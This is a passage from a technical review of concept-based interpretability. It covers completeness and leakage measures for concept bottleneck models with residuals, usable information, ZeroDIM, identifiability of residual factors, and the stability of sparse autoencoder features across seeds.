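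The left side of the identity equals I(Y; X) if the factors add no information about the label once the input is known. This is true whenever the factors can be read from the input without error. That assumption fails in the standard version of the bird photograph data set, because every photograph of a species has the same attribute values. A bird with its wing hidden is still annotated with the correct wing colour, so the annotation can contain information about the species that the photograph does not.

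*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of factors C lossless if I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X), meaning that the factors give about as much information about the label Y as the input X does. Suppose there are four equally common species, and an annotated attribute splits them into two pairs. Half of the photographs are too blurred to show anything, and the other half identify the species exactly. The attribute gives 1 bit about the species. The photographs give 2 bits half the time, or 1 bit on average, so the attribute counts as lossless. But someone who knows the attribute still learns an average of 0.5 bits about the species from the photograph, so the attribute is incomplete by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition. The two definitions agree only if the factors give no information about Y beyond what the input gives.

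The second term also limits one kind of leakage. Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C), which replaces the input X with the scores Ĉ that a network computes from it. Those scores can't contain more information about the label than the input does, so this measure is never larger than I(Y; X | C) and must be zero when the annotations are complete.

### Estimating the terms by comparing predictors

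Researchers estimate both terms of the identity like the leakage measure above, by training predictors on different inputs and subtracting their average log losses. Many papers compare accuracies instead, which are easier to read but don't convert into bits.

A full comparison uses four predictors: one given only the true factor labels, one given only the predicted factors, one given the predicted factors plus a residual, and an unconstrained network. The difference in performance between any two has more than one possible cause.

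| Step | What the gap can contain |
|---|---|
| Guessing → true labels only | Task information in the annotations, as far as the predictor can use it |
| True labels only → predicted factors only | Errors in the predicted factors, partly offset by any leakage |
| Predicted factors only → factors plus residual | Missing factors, compensation for badly predicted ones, and combinations of factors that the final predictor could not compute |
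| Factors plus residual → unconstrained network | The cost or benefit of training on factor labels, and differences in size |
| Unconstrained network → perfect prediction | Noise in the task labels, inputs that don't show the answer, and weaknesses of the network |

Noise in the task labels limits how accurate any predictor can be. If 10% of the labels in a balanced yes-no task are flipped at random, no predictor can be right more than 90% of the time on average. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label remain, no matter how many factors people annotate.

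Noise in the factor annotations is more misleading. Suppose the label equals a single factor, but annotators record that factor wrongly 10% of the time. The annotation then gives 0.53 bits about the label, and the input adds the remaining 0.47 if it clearly shows the factor. So I(Y; X | C) is large even though no factor is missing from the list, and adding more factors would be the wrong remedy.

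A weak final predictor can produce the same pattern even with perfect annotations. In an example from Debot and Marra, the label is true when exactly one of two factors is true. A linear final layer can only guess, for the same reason that a linear probe could not tell whether two signs match. If the model has a residual r, earlier layers can compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and store both in r. The final layer then only has to add them, and the loss falls to zero. Everything in r follows from the two annotated factors, even though the residual seems to supply the whole answer.

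### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for networks that are already trained. In their method, a concept is a direction in the embedding at some layer. The score takes four steps:

1. Measure how far each part of the input points along each concept direction, and set small values to zero.
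2. Train a small network g to turn these concept scores back into an embedding.
3. Pass that embedding through the remaining layers of the original network, which stay frozen.
4. Compare the accuracy with that of the original network.

If a is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

η = (best accuracy from the concept scores − a) / (accuracy of the original network − a).

For example, if the original network is right 90% of the time on a balanced yes–no task and predictions from the concept scores are right 80% of the time, then η = (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. Freezing the later layers means less computation, since only g needs training. It also means that the score applies to the network people want to explain.

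On film reviews, four concepts that the method discovered by itself had a completeness of 0.97. The full network was 90% accurate, so this corresponds to about 89% accuracy from the concepts alone. The method scores each concept separately on the ten-word stretches that make up a review, so g receives many more than four numbers, and the compression is smaller than the number of concepts suggests.

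Yeh and colleagues also divided the completeness score among the concepts. A concept's ConceptSHAP value is the average increase in η from adding it, over all possible orders of adding the concepts. Two concepts related to negative reviews received 0.28 and 0.31, and two related to positive reviews received 0.17 and 0.14. In theory the values add up to the total score of 0.97, but the published ones add up to 0.90.

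A set of concepts can be important even if its completeness score is low. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs whether an odd number of m independent yes–no factors are true. Knowing all but one of the factors doesn't help predict the output, so someone annotating them one at a time would see η stay at 0 until the last factor raised it to 1.

Another weakness of the score is that it compares accuracies rather than answers. A network and a concept-based predictor could each be right on 90% of inputs and still disagree on 20% of them. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how closely the concepts can reproduce the network's own output. It defines the completeness error as the smallest root-mean-square difference between that output and any function of the concept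 representations.

They then bound this error. Let a decoder rebuild the embedding from the concepts, and let L be the most that the output can change per unit of change in the embedding. Then

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where the fidelity error is the typical difference between the network's output and its output on the rebuilt embedding. If L is 2 and the typical reconstruction error is 0.1, the concepts can reproduce the output to within 0.2. A large reconstruction error proves nothing in the other direction, since the decoder may have lost only details that don't affect the answer.

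Kůr and colleagues distinguish this from attribution completeness, which holds if the contributions assigned to the concepts, plus a constant, add up to the output. If the decoder and the final layers are both linear, three common ways of assigning contributions agree, and the contributions add up exactly. But they add up to the model's output on the rebuilt embedding, which can differ from its output on the original embedding by the fidelity error. Contributions that add up exactly are not enough to show that the concepts account for the original prediction.

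### Usable information

In the example of the linear final layer, ordinary mutual information gives the two factors full credit, because it assumes an ideal predictor. The model's own predictor gives them none. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this dependence on the predictor part of the definition. They choose a family V of allowed predictors and define the usable information as

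I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can reach with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. Usable information is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), and it is never negative because V must let predictors ignore X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to the share of variance explained.

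Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But for a reader who can't break the code, the encrypted text has almost no usable information, while the plain text has a lot. Networks similarly increase usable information when they turn pixels into features. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about text, which is easier to learn from as embeddings than as counts of short word sequences. For the same reason, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) warns that an embedding can hold a lot of information about a label but little that a later layer can use.

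Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of V. General estimators of mutual information have no such guarantee in high dimensions. One popular kind can't return more than the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64.

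The conditional version, H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, X), measures what X adds to C. This term and the information from C alone still sum to the information from C and X together, but that total can exceed I_V(X → Y) even if the input determines the factors. Suppose an input has two bits and the annotated factor, which is also the label, records whether they differ. A linear predictor gets no information about the label from the two bits but can predict it perfectly from the factor.

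A statement such as "the factors explain 80% of the prediction" is incomplete without the class of predictor used. It helps to fit two predictors that take the true factor labels as input, a flexible one and one of the same type as the model's final layer. The flexible one estimates how much information the labels contain, and the other estimates how much of it the final layer could use on its own. If the flexible one does much better, the residual may contain combinations of known factors rather than anything new.

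### When known and unknown factors overlap

Even with perfect annotations and a suitable predictor, there may be no single answer to how much a factor explains. Let y = c + u, where c is a known factor and u is one that nobody has annotated. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of y is

1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.

The covariance between c and y is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the best linear prediction from c alone explains 1.5²/3 = 75% of the variance. By symmetry, u alone also explains 75%. Together they explain all of it, which leaves the following division:

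- Only c can supply 100% − 75% = 25%.
- Only u can supply 100% − 75% = 25%.
- Either of them can supply the other 50%.

Both 75% and 25% are correct figures for how much of y the known factor c explains. One can predict 75% of y from c alone, but would lose only 25% by deleting c and keeping u.

A penalty that makes the residual uncorrelated with c hides this choice. The part of u that is uncorrelated with c is r = u − 0.5c, which has a variance of 0.75. Substituting it gives

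y = 1.5c + r.

The variance of y is now 2.25 + 0.75 = 3, so c accounts for 75% and r for 25%. The entire shared half is now assigned to c, although the predictions are unchanged. The weight on c rises from 1 to 1.5 because it now includes the change in u that usually comes with a change in c.

Whether this is reasonable depends on why c and u are correlated, which we can't determine from correlations in the data. If c causes part of u, attributing that part's effects to c is arguably right. But if c is the camera a hospital uses and u is a property of its patients, the split attributes effects of the patients to the camera.

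Other methods make the same choice less explicitly. The information identity counts I(Y; C) first, which assigns the shared information to the known factors. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model does the same by fitting its residual predictor to what the concepts leave unexplained. Reversing the order would assign the shared half to the residual. Averaging over both orders, as ConceptSHAP does, would give c and u 50% each. A hybrid model trained jointly without a penalty may end up with any division.

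The shared part can also be negative. If y = c − u with the same variances and correlation, the variance of y is 1. Either factor alone explains 25%, both together explain 100%, and each adds 75 percentage points to what the other explains. The shared part is then −50%, so it is better read as a correction than as an amount. The known factor c looks much less useful alone than it is alongside u. It is safest to report results for the known factors alone, the residual alone, and both together.

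### Two benchmarks with deleted annotations

The accuracy gaps in the first table came from data sets from which researchers had deliberately removed some attributes, and how they did this affects what the gaps mean. Following procedures from earlier work, Marcou and colleagues kept seven of the 28 groups of bird attributes: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. For the 50 kinds of animal, they kept the attributes black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. They did not change the images or the classes.

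The table adds two designs, the stochastic bottleneck and the concept embedding model, to the earlier accuracies for the reduced sets.

| Model | Input to the final predictor | Birds, 22 attributes | Animals, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only classifier | True attributes | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck | Predicted attributes, as yes or no | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | The same, with correlations between attributes | 49.0% | 68.4% |
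| Concept embedding model | 16 numbers for each attribute | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary network | Hidden units without labels | 64.8% | 92.5% |

The label-only classifier is linear, which is sufficient here because all images of a class have the same attributes. It can count how many attributes match each class, and that count is a weighted sum, so in principle it can distinguish any two classes whose attribute lists differ. Its errors must therefore come mostly from classes with identical lists, and its 24% error rate on animals is a fairly direct measure of what the nine attributes leave out.

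About 16 of the 24 points between the hard bottleneck and the ordinary network on animals therefore require information that the nine attributes don't contain. On birds, errors in the predicted attributes could explain the entire gap.

Those errors occur even though the hard bottleneck ranks the bird attributes well, with an average AUC of 0.97. Small errors add up over many attributes. If a model got each of 22 attributes right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 22 right for only 32% of the birds. Rounding the predictions to yes or no also discards the model's uncertainty.

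A completeness score can mislead when it is calculated from the wrong accuracies. With the label-only classifier's accuracy in the numerator, the animal attributes score (76.2 − 2)/(92.5 − 2) = 0.82. The bird attributes score (84.9 − 0.5)/(64.8 − 0.5) = 1.31, which is more than complete, because annotations made for a whole species can contain information that a photograph doesn't show. With the hard bottleneck's accuracy in the numerator, the scores are 0.74 for birds and 0.73 for animals. These scores are nearly equal, but most of the loss comes from missing attributes for animals and could come from prediction errors for birds.

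The ordinary network's accuracy can also vary with its size, so it isn't a fixed upper limit. Marcou and colleagues gave its hidden layer 20 more units than the number of attributes, to match their residual model. When they removed some of the bird attributes, the layer shrank from 132 units to 42 and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.8%, even though the network doesn't use attribute labels. A wider network might have shown a larger gap between the two models. The residual model beat the smaller network on birds, with 68.2%, but only with an extra training term for corrected attributes. Without that term it reached 64.4%.

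The concept embedding model has no separate residual, but its accuracy came close to the ordinary network's on both sets. Its sixteen numbers per attribute can hold much more information than the attribute itself. Espinosa Zarlenga found a related pattern when varying the number of bird attributes, which was that bottleneck models trained to limit task leakage lost more accuracy as attributes were removed. High accuracy on an incomplete set of attributes is therefore a sign that the missing information is reaching the prediction another way.

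It is harder to say how common such incompleteness is outside benchmarks. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it is the norm, partly because people can't foresee which factors future tasks will need. Automated annotation by large pretrained models did not remove the problem in the studies he cites, where models with automatically chosen factors still tended to perform worse than ordinary networks.

### Does the model rely on its residual?

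The comparisons so far concern what the factors could explain. Debot and Marra instead measure how much a finished model relies on its residual by running it in two modes. In the default mode, the final predictor receives s and r. In the bottleneck mode, it receives s and a fixed value in place of r, such as the average of r over the training data. Their sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer. A score of 100% means that replacing r never changes the answer.

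The score needs a reasonably large test set. Debot and Marra say that a score of 60% on 1,000 images has a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%.

SIS should be compared with the agreement a constant answer would produce, because SIS can be high even when the known factors contribute nothing. Suppose a model ignores its known factors, uses only the residual r, and answers "no" to 80% of inputs. If the average value of r leads to "no", the bottleneck mode always answers "no", and SIS is 80%. SIS also doesn't detect changes in confidence that leave the answer the same.

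SIS differs from completeness because a model can rely on a residual it doesn't need. In one of Debot and Marra's examples, the known factors determine the label, and the residual is a single number that encodes the label too. The final layer is linear and puts all its weight on that number, so its weights don't show how the known factors affect the model's answer. Yet Havasi and colleagues' information share is 1, because everything in the residual follows from the known factors.

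The inequality of Kůr and colleagues expresses the same difference if we treat the bottleneck mode as a decoder that keeps s and fills in a fixed r. The fidelity error is then the typical difference between the outputs of the two modes. The completeness error can't be larger than the fidelity error, but it can be much smaller, because another function of s might reproduce the output that this model computes from r.

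Separating r from s also does not guarantee a high SIS. A residual that is independent of the known factors can still determine the answer through other information. If the final predictor ignores the residual, it does not matter for SIS how much the residual duplicates the factors. Debot and Marra also describe a model in which the residual selects one of several learned rules to apply to the factors. If the factors contain everything relevant to the task, a residual independent of them could only select rules at random.

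To reduce reliance on r, they added a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the two modes' predictions. They tested it on two tasks. In the first, models predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was male, young or attractive from other facial attributes, which are not enough to determine the answer. In the second, models added two handwritten digits, with the digits as the known factors. The digits determine the sum, but it is hard to compute with a linear layer.

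Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores. This was true even for digit addition with a final predictor flexible enough to work from the digits alone, so those models used the residual unnecessarily. With the penalty, the flexible models reached high accuracy without relying on the residual. Linear models were either accurate but fully dependent on the residual, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

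On the faces, the most accurate linear model with the penalty was right 84.75% of the time, compared with 84.94% without it. The penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points and made the final layer considerably easier to read, because it moved much of the layer's weight from the residual to named attributes. For predicting youth, for example, grey hair became one of the attributes with a large weight. But this is the most accurate of the models with a penalty, and its result doesn't show how much accuracy these models would lose without the residual.

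Two simpler methods helped less. One sets the whole residual to zero at random during training, which raised the independence score only to the extent that accuracy did not suffer. The other trains one predictor on the factors and another on the residual, then adds their outputs. It raised the score only slightly. Debot and Marra tested the penalty only on images. Their score counts changed answers, which is less informative for a language model because it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary.

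## What is in the remaining dimensions, and can it be named?

A model that relies on its residual r may be using a factor that nobody annotated, or it may be using the annotated factors in another form. The table lists five kinds of content r can hold. Its examples come from an imagined model that identifies birds with the help of annotated attributes and also reconstructs the photograph.

| What r may hold | Example | How to recognise it |
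|---|---|---|
| An unlabelled factor the task needs | Tail length, if it separates two species with the same attributes | r improves a flexible species predictor that already has the correct attributes |
| Detail needed only for reconstruction | The leaves behind the bird | Removing it spoils the rebuilt image but not the species prediction |
| A copy of a known factor | Wing colour | A probe on r recovers it, and r adds nothing to the correct attributes |
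| A combination of known factors | "Black wings and a short bill" | r improves a linear predictor that has the correct attributes, but not a flexible one |
| A trace of annotation error | The true wing colour of a bird with a wrong record | r agrees with a second, more careful annotation where the first was wrong |

Comparing images that share all their known factors helps show what else is in the residual r. Copies and combinations of those factors hardly vary among such images, so most of the remaining variation in r comes from something the annotations don't cover. The comparison also distinguishes slant, which only correlates with a digit's class, from a copy of the class, because slant still varies among images of the digit 1.

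Annotation errors can look like a missing factor, as the previous section explained, or like an imperfect copy. Suppose the records give the wrong wing colour for 100 of 1,000 birds, and r contains the true colour. A probe that reads the colour from r would match the records 90% of the time. Only annotating some images again would show that the errors were in the records rather than in r.

### ZeroDIM

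*An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, by Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen, introduced a method for data in which some factors have a few labels and the rest have none. The method, ZeroDIM, trains one classifier for each known factor, a decoder G that rebuilds the image, and a residual r for each image. Its loss has four terms:

- **Label loss.** Where a label exists, the classifier pays the usual cross-entropy.
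- **Entropy penalty.** Where no label exists, the classifier pays for being undecided. An answer such as "60% red, 30% blue, 10% green" has room for details unrelated to colour, and the penalty pushes it towards a single colour.
- **Residual penalty.** The model pays ‖r‖² and adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each dimension of r before decoding.
- **Reconstruction loss.** The decoder receives the known factors and the noisy r, and pays for differences from the original image. It uses the true labels where they exist and the classifiers' answers elsewhere.

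The total is

reconstruction + 0.001 × label loss + 0.001 × entropy + 0.0001 × ‖r‖².

Because of the noise, r needs larger values to carry more information. A dimension whose average square is P can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + P) bits, so one bit requires P = 3 and two bits require P = 15. Copying the known factors into r therefore raises the loss and gains nothing, as in Kingma and colleagues' M2.

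ZeroDIM also starts without an encoder for r. It gives each training image its own r, initialized with random numbers, and adjusts those numbers directly. The initial values are therefore unrelated to the known factors, whereas a probe can predict those factors from the outputs of even an untrained encoder. Once the values of r are optimized, ZeroDIM trains an encoder to reproduce them so that it can process new images.

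The tests used four datasets with known values for every factor: simple 3D shapes, cars, flat shapes and photographs of toys. With 1,000 labels per known factor, the supervised part scored between 0.63 and 1.00 on disentanglement, while LORD and the method of Locatello and colleagues scored at most 0.61. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the method of Locatello and colleagues, because its loss can benefit from the natural order of a factor's values and *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* did not let it use that order. Removing the entropy penalty lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.99 on the 3D shapes and from 0.80 to 0.74 on the cars.

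The section on tests covered the results of linear probes on the residual r for the 3D shapes with 1,000 labels. The table below adds results with 100 labels and for two other collections. All the factors probed were hidden during training, so higher accuracy is better.

| Hidden factor | Chance | 1,000 labels per known factor | 100 labels per known factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes: size | 13% | 75% | 47% |
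| 3D shapes: shape | 25% | 97% | 79% |
| 3D shapes: viewing angle | 7% | 79% | 48% |
| Cars: which of 183 cars | 0.5% | 51% | 23% |
| Toys: category | 20% | 59% | 41% |
| Toys: individual toy | 10% | 16% | 14% |

The hidden factors also became harder to read from r when there were fewer labels for the known factors. On the cars, this could be because the classifiers got about half of the known factors wrong. Classifier errors don't explain the result on the 3D shapes, where r contained almost no colour information even though the classifiers were still at least 98% accurate. The contents of r, or how easily a linear probe can read them, seem to depend on training details that have little to do with whether s is correct.

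The method of Locatello and colleagues left known factors in the residual r on the cars, as it had on the 3D shapes. The probe identified 64% of the cars from r, more than with ZeroDIM, but it also recovered the annotated viewing angle 86% of the time.

For real photographs, ZeroDIM got its labels from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions that places pictures and sentences in the same embedding space. Someone writes a phrase for each value of a factor, such as "a person with blond hair", and the method labels only the images that match it best. An image that matches no value, or more than one, stays unlabelled. In a model trained on animal faces, changing the species while keeping the residual r fixed preserved the animal's pose, which nobody had annotated. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures. The method also has trouble drawing regions that vary a lot, such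 as hairstyles.

ZeroDIM is designed to make r independent of the known factors, though its creators accept that this is impossible when the real factors are correlated. Marcou and colleagues instead argue that the known factors and the residual should be neither independent nor redundant, and their 2026 model describes both with one joint distribution. Such a residual could, for example, represent a digit's slant itself, rather than only the part of the slant that the digit's class doesn't explain.

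### Why training does not fix the axes of r

Suppose a decoder G rebuilds images from s and r. Take any invertible function T, store r* = T(r) instead of r, and use the decoder

G*(s, r*) = G(s, T⁻¹(r*)).

The new decoder undoes T and then does what the old one did, so it produces the same images. The rotation that mixed slant and stroke width earlier is one such T, but T can also bend and stretch r. ZeroDIM's penalties exclude some choices of T, since stretching r changes its size relative to the noise. They don't exclude rotations, which change neither ‖r‖² nor the distribution of the noise. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* therefore treats r as a single unit whose dimensions may remain entangled with one another.

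The remixing can differ between classes. Suppose slants are distributed symmetrically around zero, and the network stores the slant of a 4 unchanged but reverses the sign for a 9. The decoder is given the class, so it can correct the sign, and r is still independent of the class. But copying r from a 4 to a 9 would reverse the slant. The animal pictures suggest that ZeroDIM did not do this with pose, but its loss doesn't prevent it.

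Recovering the whole block is a more realistic goal. A network block-identifies a group of factors if its output contains all the information about that group and nothing else, which means that the output equals h(true factors) for some invertible function h. The conditions under which this is possible come from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They consider pairs of views of the same input. Some factors, which they call content, are the same in both views, and the others, called style, may change. Their main assumptions are:

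- The factors are continuous, and a smooth, invertible process turns them into the input, so the input loses no information about them.
- All combinations of factor values are possible, although some may be rare.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing between views, including by a small amount.
- The number of content dimensions is known.

The factors don't have to be independent, and content may influence style. Under these assumptions, a smooth encoder g block-identifies the content if it minimises

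average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x′ are the two views and H is the entropy of the output. The first term removes everything that may change between views. The second rewards outputs that are as spread out as possible, so the encoder has a reason to keep all the content. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect minimum.

Applying this theorem to r requires pairs that share every unlabelled factor and differ in the known ones. The rotated digits of Hejna and colleagues are such pairs, but most labelled collections have none, so the theorem doesn't cover an r trained from ordinary labels. Pairing two different photographs of the same species wouldn't help, because the shared block would then include the species, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to the factors that change.

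*Learning ABCs* (Murphy, Jampani and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for learning the factors that vary when a known factor is held fixed. It groups images by the known factor, for example all pictures of one car, and trains an encoder to match images in one group with those in another. Because all pictures in a group show the same car, the encoder has to tell them apart by other factors, such as orientation, and so it learns those. The encoder keeps only the information that matching requires. It recovered more of the varying factors with larger groups, because finding the right match required finer distinctions. The method doesn't guarantee how the embedding arranges these factors.

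In a simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues with five content and five style factors, the encoder's output explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. It explained 6% to 7% of the variation in style when all the factors were independent, 37% when factors were correlated only within each group, and 80% when content influenced style. Content could account for most of the 80%, since it predicts style in that case. But it gives no information about style in the 37% case, so the training seems to have met the theorem's conditions only approximately.

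Extra assumptions can fix the axes too. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Visual Embeddings with Minimal Distributional Assumptions*, assume that each factor affects different pixels and that a trained encoder represents the factors as directions in its embedding. They compute how strongly each pixel affects each dimension, then look for new axes that are each affected by different pixels. In their example, floor colour and background colour were correlated in the training data, and an autoencoder designed for disentanglement mixed them. The new method separated them, which makes sense because the floor and background occupy different parts of the picture.

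Slant and stroke width change many of the same pixels, so they don't meet this assumption. Leemann and colleagues also prove a version for factors whose effects overlap but are at right angles, as in the theory of Simon and colleagues. This version also requires the relative strengths of these effects to differ between images.

### Five ways to find a name

The oldest way to name a dimension of r is to vary it, decode the results and look at what changes. Cheung and colleagues found slant this way. The remixing argument implies that a single dimension may change several things at once, as the autoencoder's axes did with floor and background colour. The effect may also depend on the starting image, so a name based on a few 4s might be wrong for 9s. Moving a dimension too far can give the decoder a combination that was absent from its training, and the resulting picture is weak evidence about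 real inputs.

Swapping all of r between two inputs avoids choosing an axis. If the decoded image of a cat takes on the fox's head position, then r contains pose, however its dimensions are arranged. A swap can also expose a copy, because the cat would start to look like a fox. Swapping doesn't reveal which dimensions hold the pose, and it doesn't work well if the network stores pose differently for cats and foxes, as in the example with reversed slants. Both methods need a decoder, which a hybrid concept bottleneck model usually lacks.

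Metadata withheld from training can be used to check what the residual dimensions encode without relying on visual judgment. ZeroDIM's probes for hidden factors do this, and Müller and colleagues similarly found camera information in the free dimensions of their retinal model. However, this method can find only properties that someone has recorded, and a dimension that matches one may instead encode something correlated with it. Testing many pairs also produces false matches. Comparing the 256 residual dimensions that ZeroDIM used for photographs with 40 unrelated metadata fields would involve 10,240 comparisons, and about 500 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

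#### Adding candidate factors one at a time

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the residual with named factors. They used CLIP, which lets them score an image on any word by comparing the image's embedding with the word's. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score each image on a starting list of words and train a linear classifier on the scores.
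2. Add a small number of free vectors to the model, and train them to correct the remaining errors while keeping the first classifier fixed.
3. Remove one free vector and train a new one in its place. An extra loss pulls the new vector towards the five closest words in a large list of candidates.
4. Repeat until every free vector has a name.

The original words did not separate the example images of honeybees and dragonflies, but adding "nectar" did. Adding "rough" likewise separated hawthorn fruit from peaches. Over the whole procedure, the model's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 89.8% on animals and from 43.6% to 66.2% on fruit. On birds it rose only from 59.9% to 62.4%, while a linear classifier on the full CLIP embedding reached 72.1%. Shang and colleagues think common words may not capture the small differences between similar species.

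Better accuracy doesn't confirm that the names are right. A picture tagged "nectar" may simply contain a flower. Shang and colleagues also point out that if a list has as many words as the embedding has dimensions, one can generally reconstruct the embedding from the word scores. Almost any list of that length would then work equally well, whether or not its words are relevant. Their lists were much shorter relative to the number of classes than those of some competitors, but the same effect can begin before the number of words reaches the number of dimensions.

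The candidate list also limits the possible answers. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) filled gaps in a similar model for a bird, the yellow-breasted chat. One list produced "tree", and another produced "melodious song". A photograph can't show a song, so the second name must stand for something else that the model associates with this species. The paper suggests such words might inspire experts, which is reasonable if the experts treat them as guesses.

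#### Sparse decomposition

A sparse autoencoder looks for names in a much longer list of directions. It rewrites an embedding h as

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … ,

where b is a constant vector, each eᵢ is a learned direction, usually called a feature, and most of the weights zᵢ are zero for any one input. There can be many more features than dimensions. To name a feature, researchers look at the inputs where its weight is large, and they often have a language model write the description. Another automated test then checks whether the description predicts where the feature is active.

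This could be useful for a residual made up of rare properties, since each property would need its own direction only when it occurs. But which features are chosen also depends on training. Studies of this have mainly used whole embeddings from language models, so they are only indirect evidence about the residual r.

### Do names survive a new random seed?

If a name describes something in the embedding, repeating the analysis with a different random seed should find the same thing. In an early test, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and described its training as robust to the choice of seed.

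Overlap was lower in larger comparisons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared in Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features. Overlap generally fell as the number of features rose, and an older type of sparse autoencoder was more consistent, which may explain the earlier results.

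These figures are generous, if anything, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. By that standard, the even mixture of slant and stroke width from the first section would count as the same feature as slant.

A feature could have a good description and still be unstable across runs. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a description about small groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, features shared by more runs had better descriptions.

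Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the training 96 times on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features per run. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features appeared in at least 95% of them, and a tenth appeared in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data as in the main experiments, about 8% of features were still unstable.

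Removing unstable features, even four times as many, damaged the reconstructed embeddings and the model's next-word predictions much less than removing stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, which more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the same freedom to remix that affects r. They built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Different runs recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but a learned feature in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the runs found similar planes.

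In GPT-2, one run's unstable features also lay mostly within the space spanned by another run's unstable features. This result is less striking than the artificial one because the unstable features filled a space with an effective size of about 60% of the embedding's dimensions, and two spaces that large overlap a great deal by chance. The researchers don't claim that remixing accounts for every unstable feature.

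Whole blocks are not always stable either. In an image experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the two views differed only in their colours, so the encoder should always have kept the object's position. Over three seeds, its output explained an average of 59% of the variation in position, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. Some of that spread may come from combining several directions of movement.

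A useful test of the residual r would be to train the entire model several times and predict one run's residual from another's with a flexible regression, in both directions. High accuracy would mean that the residual block contains much the same information in each run. Matching individual dimensions between runs would then show whether that information also lies along the same axes. Only dimensions that match are good candidates for individual names.

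### Can people recognise the names?

Automated scores are a poor substitute for human judgement here. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable across seeds, yet their automatic descriptions could still score highly. A description may fit because the input words produce regular patterns in any network, even an untrained one.

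The evidence for names in image residuals is weaker still. Example pictures support the names "nectar" and "rough", and edited photographs support ZeroDIM's claim about pose. Someone who already knows the proposed name can easily see it in such pictures. A blind test would show people inputs with high and low values of a residual dimension, or decoded images before and after a change to that dimension, and ask them to choose its name from several options. The test should include random directions in r, because people may find plausible names for those as well. With four options, people would have to choose the proposed name clearly more than 25% of the time, and by a larger margin than they choose the names given to random directions. The section on the 8-billion-parameter language model covers a human rating study of concepts discovered in that model.

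## Does correcting a known factor still work when there is a residual?

If a plain concept bottleneck model wrongly detects a bone spur and a radiologist corrects the error, the predicted arthritis grade should fall. A hybrid model also has a residual r, which normally stays the same during a correction. If r also encodes the bone spur, the grade may barely change.

### Why change a factor instead of probing for it?

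To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read, one has to change the embedding and see how the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), researchers removed a property such as part of speech from a language model's word embeddings and measured the effect on its predictions. They did this by repeatedly training a linear probe for the property and deleting the directions it relied on. Because any deletion can damage a model, they compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions. They found that a property can be easy to read from the embeddings even though the model doesn't use it for its predictions.

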